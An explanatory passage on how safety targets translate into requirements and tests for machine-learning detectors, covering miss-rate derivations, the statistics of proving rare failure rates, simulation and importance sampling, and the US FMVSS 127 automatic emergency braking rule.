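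The detector still misses one image in 1,000, and only the grouping of the misses has changed. A faster camera would not solve the problem, because a detector that can't recognise someone in three images may not recognise them in thirty. To meet the target at this miss rate, the engineers would have to show that only about one miss in 20,000 persists. They could not learn this from a test set of unrelated photographs, because it contains no sequences in which a miss could persist.

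### An aircraft that watches for signs

Pai also derives a requirement on a neural network from a safety target, for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning. A camera sends images to the network, and ordinary code confirms a sign if the network has detected one in enough of the last twelve images.

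The aircraft's speed and the available distance determine the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. It travels 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves about 19 metres for detection, or 1.2 seconds, during which the network processes its twelve images.

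Pai takes the safety target from an earlier assessment of the system. The assessment rates loss of the warning as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, and it limits such losses to one per thousand flight hours. A fault tree sets the share of that limit for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 per flight. Assuming two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours, this becomes 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

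The next step is to choose how many detections confirm a sign. Pai chooses six out of twelve, so the warning fails if the network misses seven or more images. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images the network misses. The result equals the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, so the network may miss one image in ten, and the calculated failure rate falls to about 1 in 20,000. Requiring fewer than six detections would let the network miss more images but would make false warnings more likely.

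The method has an advantage over picking a score that seems acceptable, because an assessor can trace 0.1 back through each step to the harm the system is supposed to prevent. If someone disputes the pilot's reaction time or the number of signs, the assessor can recalculate.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that images are independent. Pai acknowledges that images from a moving camera are correlated, but argues that the formula can still be used to set requirements, as long as it is not used to verify that the finished system meets them. Verification has to use realistic, correlated images.

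Without this proviso, a network could meet the per-image requirement and still fail far too often. Suppose it detects nine out of every ten signs in all their images but never detects the tenth, perhaps because that sign is faded. It misses one image in ten, as the requirement allows, but the warning fails on one approach in ten, 500 times the target. This network would not meet Pai's full list of requirements, which also includes the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. However, the tester would have to check that limit on whole approaches to signs, so the per-image figure does not remove the need for that harder test.

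For simplicity, Pai also assumes that the camera works, that the image data arrive uncorrupted and in order, that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign, and that the conditions of use do not drift in a way that changes the miss rate. Pai says that leaving out false detections makes the present requirements more optimistic than they should be. The target is also lenient because the pilot is the main safeguard. The warehouse robot has nobody at its controls, and its allowance per encounter is 4,000 times smaller than the aircraft's allowance per taxi operation.

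### Why a high score is not a safety measure

Developers usually describe a detector with a few standard scores. One is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. If people are in front of the robot for one minute in each hour, a detector that never reports a person is right on about 59 of every 60 images, an accuracy of 98%.

Recall, the share of people present that the detector finds, is closer to what safety requires. It is one minus the miss rate, so Pai's requirement amounts to a recall of at least 90%. But recall is the same whether misses are scattered or persistent. Missing a person twenty metres away also lowers it as much as missing one at 1.5 metres, although the robot has many more chances to detect the distant one. Recall also averages over kinds of people. If a test set shows 1,000 people, five of them kneeling, a detector that misses all five and nobody else has a recall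 of 99.5%.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. Low precision causes needless stops, which are mostly a nuisance, though workers may look for ways to switch off a robot that keeps stopping for cartons. Many developers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which weights them equally. A detector with 99% precision and 99% recall has an F1 score of 0.99. If lowering the threshold raises recall to 99.9% and cuts precision to 90%, the score drops to about 0.95, even though the detector now misses a tenth as many people.

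These scores help engineers compare versions of a detector and find faults. For the robot's safety target, they would instead have to measure the share of encounters in which the detector recognises the person too late for the robot to stop. They would also need separate results for people who are kneeling, partly hidden or otherwise unusual, so that good results for everyone else do not hide a group that the detector routinely misses.

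## How much testing would show that the target is met?

The most direct way to measure how often the warehouse robot fails is to let it meet people under supervision and count the times it reacts too late. The target allows one dangerous failure in 20 million encounters, so the engineers will hope to count none. If they do count none, they can put an upper limit on how often the robot is likely to fail, though they can't conclude that it never will.

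### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

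p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 95% describes the test, not the particular robot. Any robot with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. A robot that has just passed may still have a failure rate above the limit and have passed by chance.

### Fifty trials in a laboratory

Some robot arms run on a learned manipulation policy, a network that turns camera images into arm movements. A laboratory tests the policy by having it attempt a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and recording each attempt as a success or a failure. If it succeeds in all fifty of fifty attempts, the limit is 3 ÷ 50, so the policy may still fail up to about 6% of the time. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding in all fifty attempts.

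Trials are slow because a person has to reset the task, watch each attempt and judge it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) gives 10 and 50 as examples of the number of trials a laboratory can run. Ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Most policies fail in some trials, and the laboratory then reports an interval for the true success rate. For 45 successes in 50 trials, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. If a second policy succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, that is only weak evidence that it is worse, because two equally good policies would differ by five or more successes in about one comparison in five.

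Adding trials until a difference looks convincing makes false positives more likely. An experimenter who applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, will wrongly find a difference between two equal policies about 19% of the time. Snyder and colleagues propose a sequential test that sets stricter thresholds in advance, so the experimenter can check the results along the way and stop early without raising the overall error rate. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares policies in blind, randomised trials to guard against another source of error.

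These are sensible ways to choose between two policies, but they are far too weak to show that a safety target like the warehouse robot's is met. A 6% limit is over a million times what that target allows per encounter.

### Sixty million encounters

To show with 95% confidence that it meets its target of 5 dangerous failures per 100 million encounters, the warehouse robot needs a clean record of:

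3 ÷ 0.00000005 = 60 million encounters

At 20 encounters an hour, that is 3 million robot-hours. The fleet of fifty robots would take thirty years.

Even then, a detector that only just meets the target would probably fail the test. It would have three dangerous failures on average in 60 million encounters, and only a 5% chance of having none. A detector ten times better than the target would pass about 74% of the time. The engineers could plan from the start to allow one failure, but they would then need about 95 million encounters to support the same claim. They therefore have to build a detector much safer than the target requires or accept a high risk of failing the test.

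### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

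The required mileage grows quickly if the cars are not perfect or the claim is more ambitious. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

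Less severe harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches that rate, and the fleet could drive them in two months. But drivers do not report every injury, so the human rate is uncertain. Human rates also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the fatality rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

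*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years and the 275 million about five months. But running a fleet of that size amounts to deploying the car, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show before release that the target is met, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommend adding simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators can revise as they learn more.

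### The limits that aviation ran into

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with aircraft software. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

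They call failure rates below one per 10 million hours "ultrareliability". The warehouse robot's target of one failure per million hours falls in their "moderate" range. Fully testing the robot against that target would be extremely expensive, but it would not take millions of years.

Testing brings diminishing returns, even when engineers repair each fault it exposes and use the trend to predict future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* with data from a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a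 new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time. This is a particular worry with a learned component, because retraining the detector on kneeling people can change how it responds to everyone else.

Another possible shortcut is to test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the robot has the person detector and a laser scanner, and each misses someone in one encounter out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person in one encounter out of 100 million, a fifth of the rate the target allows. Confirming each safeguard's rate would take only 30,000 encounters without a miss.

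The saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly take this as support for independence. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so a failure of one version makes it more likely that another will fail too. In the warehouse, a pallet that hides a picker from the camera may also hide them from the scanner.

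Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record says about the future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives the even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on. After 10,000 clean test hours, the fleet of fifty robots has a 9% chance of getting through its first year, or 100,000 hours, without a dangerous failure. The engineers would need 1.9 million clean test hours to raise that chance to 95%.

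According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s was more cautious, telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This limit pushes designers to add separate safeguards.

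### What prior evidence buys

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method mentioned earlier for aircraft, uses what they already have reason to believe without asking them to invent beliefs they do not hold. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

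An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of these. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level". The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

For the warehouse robot, suppose the assessors are 90% confident that the robot is a hundred times better than its target, with at most 5 failures in 10 billion encounters. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good robot only just reaches this level and a bad one only just misses the target, because a clean record has the most trouble telling those two apart. Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the good robot. For 95% confidence they must rise to 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. A clean record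 of n encounters multiplies the odds by:

e^((p − ε) × n)

Here p is the target and ε is the better level that the assessors believe in. The result reaches 2.1 at about 15 million encounters, a quarter of the original 60 million. The same formula gives the 69 million miles without a death that Zhao and colleagues report for cars, down from 275 million.

Weak prior evidence makes the test longer. If the assessors start with only 10% confidence that the target is met, the robot needs 104 million clean encounters and the car 476 million miles. At 50%, the robot needs almost exactly 60 million, as it did without prior evidence. At 95%, it needs no testing, because the assessors already have the confidence that the test was supposed to provide.

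The assessors therefore need good grounds for their 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. However long the clean record, the method also cannot support a claim better than the level named at the start.

The advantage also disappears if a failure occurs. In one example, the cars have had one fatal crash and the company wants to claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The conservative method then requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, whereas a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion.

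### Assumptions that fail in practice

All of these figures assume that the test resembles the robot's real work. Testers should draw encounters at random, in the proportions the robot will meet in use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that simply using a system "randomly" does not achieve this. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct. Suppose nobody kneels behind a pallet at the test site, but at a customer's site this happens once in 100,000 encounters and the detector always misses the person. The robot could complete 60 million test encounters without failing and then fail dangerously at 200 times the permitted rate at the customer's site.

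Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no general way to infer software's failure rate in one environment from its failure rate in another. Builders can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry in use and infer that it will hold less. Software has no single measure of stress like weight, since a particular combination of ordinary events may cause a failure. The warehouse robot may pass a test in a crowded aisle and fail in a quiet one where the light comes from behind.

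The trials must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ (lambda). When failures are rare, the probability of a clean run of n trials is roughly:

e^(−(1 − λ) × p × n)

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs averaging ten. For the same overall failure rate there are only a tenth as many runs, so a tester is more likely to miss them all. Sixty million encounters then provide only as much information as 6 million independent ones, so the robot needs 600 million to show that it meets the target. Similar clustering could occur if the same forty workers keep passing the same shelves during the test, and the robot then moves to a site where workers wear a different uniform.

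Dependence between tests does not always matter this much. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a difference too large to ignore. It also finds that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. This is plausible because a tester would also see a long record without failures if failures came in rare, large clusters.

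Finally, the software has to stay the same. On the strictest view, retraining the detector resets the count to zero. The National Academies observe that small changes to training data, model parameters or the place of use can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record can count towards a new one. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessors are certain that it is no worse, but another 19 million if they are 99% sure.

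At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test. The assessors had strong evidence about the old version's design, but for the new version they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. For a company that retrains every few weeks, the difference between 99% and 80% could determine whether testing can ever keep up with its updates.

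### Making rare events common

A simulator can save much of this time by leaving out the driving between encounters. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would take over a million years. If the program received one input an hour and took a tenth of a second to process it, testers could skip the waiting and finish in about 32 years. Real flight software is busy all the time, so they could not do this, but the warehouse robot meets people only 20 times an hour. If a computer can simulate one encounter per second, a hundred computers could run 60 million in a week.

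Developers already rely heavily on simulation. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

Engineers can save still more time by making dangerous situations more frequent in simulation than they are in reality and correcting for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose that one in 100,000 real warehouse encounters involves a picker kneeling behind a pallet, and that the detector reacts too late in one in 500 of these encounters and never in any others. The robot's true failure rate is then 2 in 100 million encounters, which meets the target, and an ordinary simulation would produce one failure in every 50 million encounters on average.

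The engineers change the simulator so that half of all encounters involve a kneeling picker, which makes kneeling 50,000 times as common as in reality. They run 100,000 encounters. About 50,000 involve kneeling, and in about 100 of these the detector reacts too late. Because the simulator produced each of these situations 50,000 times too often, each failure counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure:

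100 × (1 ÷ 50,000) ÷ 100,000 = 2 in 100 million

This is the correct rate. In general, each failure in situation x receives the weight P(x) ÷ Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of the situation in reality and Q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. An ordinary simulation would need 5 billion encounters to produce 100 failures, so the method is 50,000 times faster.

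The speed-up applies only to failures that the engineers have made more frequent. Suppose the detector also fails in one of every 10 million encounters with standing people, perhaps because of a reflection on the floor. The simulation's 50,000 encounters with standing people would almost certainly include no such failure. The engineers would still report 2 in 100 million, although the true rate would be six times that and more than twice the target.

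Deciding which events to make more frequent is harder in traffic, because a dangerous situation may develop over many small movements by several vehicles. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make this choice. Starting from records of ordinary driving, the vehicles learned when a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, would be most revealing. Most moments in traffic involve no danger, so the researchers removed those from the training data and kept the critical ones.

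They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer simulated the vehicles around it. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to estimating death rates, the 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The weighting kept the estimated crash rate unbiased, but only for the driving that the model describes. If real drivers do something that the model treats as impossible, the weighting cannot correct for the omission.

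### When a simulator is credible

Simulated failure rates can be wrong because the simulator contains the wrong mix of situations or represents a situation badly. An error in the mix directly affects the estimated failure rate. If kneeling pickers appear in one of every 10,000 real encounters but only one of every 100,000 simulated ones, the robot's real failure rate is ten times the estimate and four times the target. Engineers can at least check the frequency of kneeling pickers without running the robot, by counting them in recordings from many warehouses.

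Errors of representation are harder to find. A simulated camera image may lack the glare, dust and sensor noise of a real one, and a detector may respond to differences that a person would not notice. As with the fifty networks in the Google experiment, good results on one kind of image do not guarantee good results on another. A simulator can also rank two detectors correctly but give the wrong failure rate for both, so a developer could use it to choose between them, but an assessor could not rely on it to check whether either meets a numerical target.

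Physical parts can cause similar surprises. A workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, including where the arm should take hold and how much force it should apply, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limitations then caused problems for some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

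Engineers make a simulator credible by running the same encounters in simulation and in the real world and comparing the results at each step, from the camera image and the detector's score to the stopping distance. They also need to state the conditions under which the comparison no longer applies. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June proposal to amend the UN texts on automated driving, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

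Such comparisons mostly cover ordinary events, but the safety target concerns rare ones. Suppose the simulator and reality agree on whether the robot stops in time in 99.9% of encounters. The remaining disagreements are still 20,000 times as common as the failures that the target allows. If even a small share of them are real failures that the simulator shows as safe stops, the estimate is useless. Checking the simulator's overall failure rate directly would require the 60 million real encounters that the simulator was meant to replace. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that experiments can disprove a model of software failure but cannot confirm it at failure rates too low to observe.

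Engineers need fewer trials if they test one known situation at a time. If a person really is kneeling behind a pallet in one of every 100,000 encounters, the detector can fail in one of every 200 such cases before this situation alone uses up the robot's whole allowance. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 600 trials without a failure would support that limit. A team could stage them on a warehouse floor, using realistic dummies in different clothes, poses and lighting. The team could repeat the trials whenever it retrained the detector and use the results to check the simulator on the events where its errors matter most. But it would need a separate set of trials for every other situation in which the detector might fail, including those nobody has thought of.

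## Can a fixed performance test serve as the standard?

A regulator can write a staged trial of one known situation into law by specifying the test dummy, speeds, lighting and pass mark. The United States has done this for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when it is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted enough. Most AEB systems recognise pedestrians with a learned component, so the American rule shows how a fixed test works on such a component.

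### The emergency braking standard

The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), covers cars and other vehicles weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the automatic emergency braking system to operate at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when the car approaches another vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it approaches a pedestrian. Testers check part of that range on a track. A car approaching a stopped vehicle must avoid touching it from any speed up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately. Other tests use a slower vehicle and one that brakes ahead of the car.

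The pedestrian tests use an adult and a child mannequin in six set-ups.

| What the mannequin does | Car's speed (km/h) | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks in from the right, across a quarter of the car's width | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult walks in from the right, to the middle of the car | 10–60 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult jogs in from the left, to the middle | 10–60 | Day |
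| Child walks out from behind two parked cars, to the middle | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult stands in the path, facing away | 10–55 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |

The dark tests matter because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the notice that adopted the rule. To pass a run, the car must not touch the mannequin. A car that braked for everything would do well on that measure, so testers also drive the car under test at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked cars, where it must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking.

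The system has little time to react to the hidden child. If the parked cars stand as close to the car's path as the rule allows, the child comes into view about 2.2 metres from the middle of the path and reaches it 1.6 seconds later. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry track, must start braking 0.8 seconds before it would otherwise reach the child. That leaves 0.8 seconds to recognise the child and build up brake pressure, enough for the warehouse robot's camera to take eight images. The stopping-distance test in Standard No. 135 does not include this time.

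### The argument over "no contact"

Carmakers objected strongly to the pass mark. Honda, Nissan, Volkswagen and their trade association told NHTSA that avoiding all contact with another vehicle was not practicable at the proposed speeds. Many companies wanted a mixed rule that would require cars to avoid contact at low speeds but only to slow down at higher ones. The parts suppliers' association, MEMA, suggested about 40 km/h as the boundary. Honda argued that to avoid all contact, a car would have to brake earlier, while its recognition of the obstacle was still unreliable, and would therefore brake unnecessarily more often.

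Supporters included the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In its tests, some existing systems had avoided every collision at 70 km/h, the highest speed it had tested. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety pointed out that track conditions are nearly ideal, so a strict pass mark would leave some margin for worse conditions on the road.

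Mitsubishi proposed allowing a light impact, arguing that hitting the back of another car at 10 km/h is about as harmless as missing it. This would have given the detector very little extra time, because a car that brakes fully from 80 km/h and hits the target at 10 km/h has started braking only about 43 centimetres, or a fiftieth of a second, too late. Requiring the car only to slow down would have been a much larger concession.

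NHTSA kept the no-contact rule mainly because it expected the rule to bring the greatest safety benefit. The rule also helps make tests repeatable, since hitting the target may change it slightly for the next run. Fiat Chrysler complained that the word "collide" was vague, because the soft cover of the target vehicle wrinkles and flutters. The standard limits the flutter to 10 millimetres.

A no-contact requirement is awkward for a component that fails occasionally. Under Standard No. 135, a car passes if one of its six stops is short enough, but FMVSS 127 has no such allowance. A best-of-six rule would be far too generous here, since a car that hit the mannequin in half its runs would pass 98% of the time. Without retries, though, the maker is promising that the car will avoid contact in every run. The pedestrian set-ups allow 602 different runs, counting only whole-number speeds. If a car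 avoids the mannequin in 99% of runs, independently, it has about a 0.2% chance of completing all 602 without contact, but an 82% chance of passing if the tester makes only twenty runs.

In its research for the rule, NHTSA had run only one test per vehicle at each speed in each scenario. The carmakers' association considered this too little testing to show that the results were repeatable. Many companies also noted that no vehicle had met all the proposed requirements.

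### The deadline moves

NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029 to comply. It argued that the technology was mature enough, since many vehicles from the 2019 and 2020 model years had repeatedly avoided the targets at speeds above those in its existing tests. It estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 non-fatal injuries.

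On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. Small-volume makers, and companies that complete or alter vehicles, would have until 2032. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, Jonathan Morrison said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, and proposes to clarify how far a test speed may vary.

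The extension is only a proposal. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change, and that a court challenge to the rule is on hold. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd that the government was meanwhile speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

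IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have completed a voluntary promise to fit emergency braking to nearly all U.S. vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But that promise concerned low-speed braking, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h, outside its range. The test has therefore exposed a gap between having the equipment and having equipment that works when it is most needed. It has not yet closed that gap, because manufacturers must also be able to meet a binding test.

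### What "objective" means in American law

That last condition comes from the Safety Act of 1966, which requires a federal vehicle standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 case about crash tests for airbags, a federal appeals court held that a test is objective if it can produce identical results when the conditions are exactly duplicated, and if compliance depends on instrument readings instead of someone's opinion. The court found that NHTSA had not specified its crash dummy precisely enough, so two laboratories could have followed the rule and got different results.

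This condition matters because manufacturers certify their own cars. If NHTSA later tests a car and gets a different result, the company may face a recall even though it acted in good faith. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirms that any standard for automated driving would have to meet the same conditions, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies.

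A test must be repeatable, so a standard can require that a car not touch a mannequin at 50 km/h, but not that it "drive carefully", because that result would depend on who is watching. This requirement also favours situations that testers can set up twice, and many dangerous ones are hard to reproduce. FMVSS 127 excludes rain and fog from its tests because they can't be reproduced exactly. It also requires clean sensors, a dry road and no stray objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, and it doesn't allow testers to drive towards a low sun.

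The lighting rules also leave a wide gap. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's headlamps. Dusk and most street-lit roads lie between the two. The standard does not test whether a car that works in both conditions also works under street lamps. A manufacturer could reasonably expect it to, but for a learned component that is an assumption.

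### From braking to driving

FMVSS 127 tests one function of a car that a person is driving. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced a rulemaking for cars that drive themselves, RIN 2127-AM99, which it expects to lead to at least one binding standard. The agency plans to identify "behavioural competencies", things that an automated car must be able to do in traffic, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests.

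Recent incidents suggest some candidate tests. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and Morrison has called on companies to keep their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews. A school-bus test might place a bus on a two-lane road with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car would approach from the front or behind at a speed chosen from a range. It would pass the test if it stopped at least a stated distance from the bus and stayed there until the arm folded in.

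The agency also intends to find metrics that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. These could provide evidence, which fixed tests often lack, that a test result matters on the road. For example, stopping distance from the test bus is a useful measure if cars that stop further away also pass fewer real buses illegally. If the two are unrelated, the test doesn't predict illegal passing, even though it is repeatable.

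The work is at an early stage. NHTSA scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, but that step only collects comments, and the agency must still publish a proposal and a final rule before a test binds any manufacturer. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on a framework that would define and assess the safety of automated driving objectively, and nearly six years later there is still no such standard. Morrison told Bloomberg, in the interview that Claims Journal republished, that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The U.S. Department of Transportation again promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published in September 2026.

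### What a fixed test does well

The certainty of a fixed test helps both manufacturers and regulators. Engineers know what they have to achieve before they start designing, and a small company faces the same test as a large one. The regulator needs a track, some mannequins and a car from a dealer, and its staff do not have to understand the neural network. A manufacturer has little room to dispute the result if its car hits a mannequin.

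A fixed test also lets buyers compare products, which can lead manufacturers to improve them even when the law doesn't require it. NHTSA rates cars for buyers through its New Car Assessment Program. By its 2024 figures, about 65% of new vehicles met the program's tests for braking behind another vehicle. NHTSA considered this a success but not enough, because earlier safety features had reached only about 70% of vehicles while their adoption depended on such ratings.

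There is some evidence that emergency braking helps on real roads, not just on test tracks. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that vehicles with emergency braking have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes and 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. These figures compare cars with and without the equipment, so they do not show that passing FMVSS 127 in particular would prevent a given share of crashes.

Even a crude test would be useful for the warehouse robot. If the robot had to stop for a mannequin moved into its path 1.5 metres ahead, a detector that never recognised people would fail on the first run.

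### A reflective jacket

The first argument against fixed tests is that a pass reveals little about untested situations. No equation like the one for stopping distances links a detector's results in different situations, and a change that looks trivial to a person can greatly affect those results.

In January 2025, IIHS published an experiment with three 2023 models that have pedestrian emergency braking: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Researchers drove each car at about 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. The outfits included plain black clothing, a reflective jacket and clothing with reflective strips like those road workers wear.

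The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs, while the Forester hit it only once. Workers wear the strips for safety, but the strips made them harder for the Honda and the Mazda to detect. Strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a person, but the researchers suggested that they had confused the cars' sensors.

Tests of three models at one speed cannot show how common the problem is, though the Forester's result shows that makers can avoid it. FMVSS 127 would not detect the problem because it varies the mannequin's movement and the lighting but not the clothing. A car could therefore pass every run and still fail to brake at night for a road worker in a reflective jacket. NHTSA could add a reflective jacket to the test now that the problem is known, but it could not have deduced the need for one from results with the standard mannequin.

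A clean record in the test also supports only a limited claim. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 600 runs without contact would support a failure rate below about 0.5%, and only for the mannequin and track used in the test.

### Tuning to the test

Manufacturers also know what is in the test and design for it. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner, which made drivers safer. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver.

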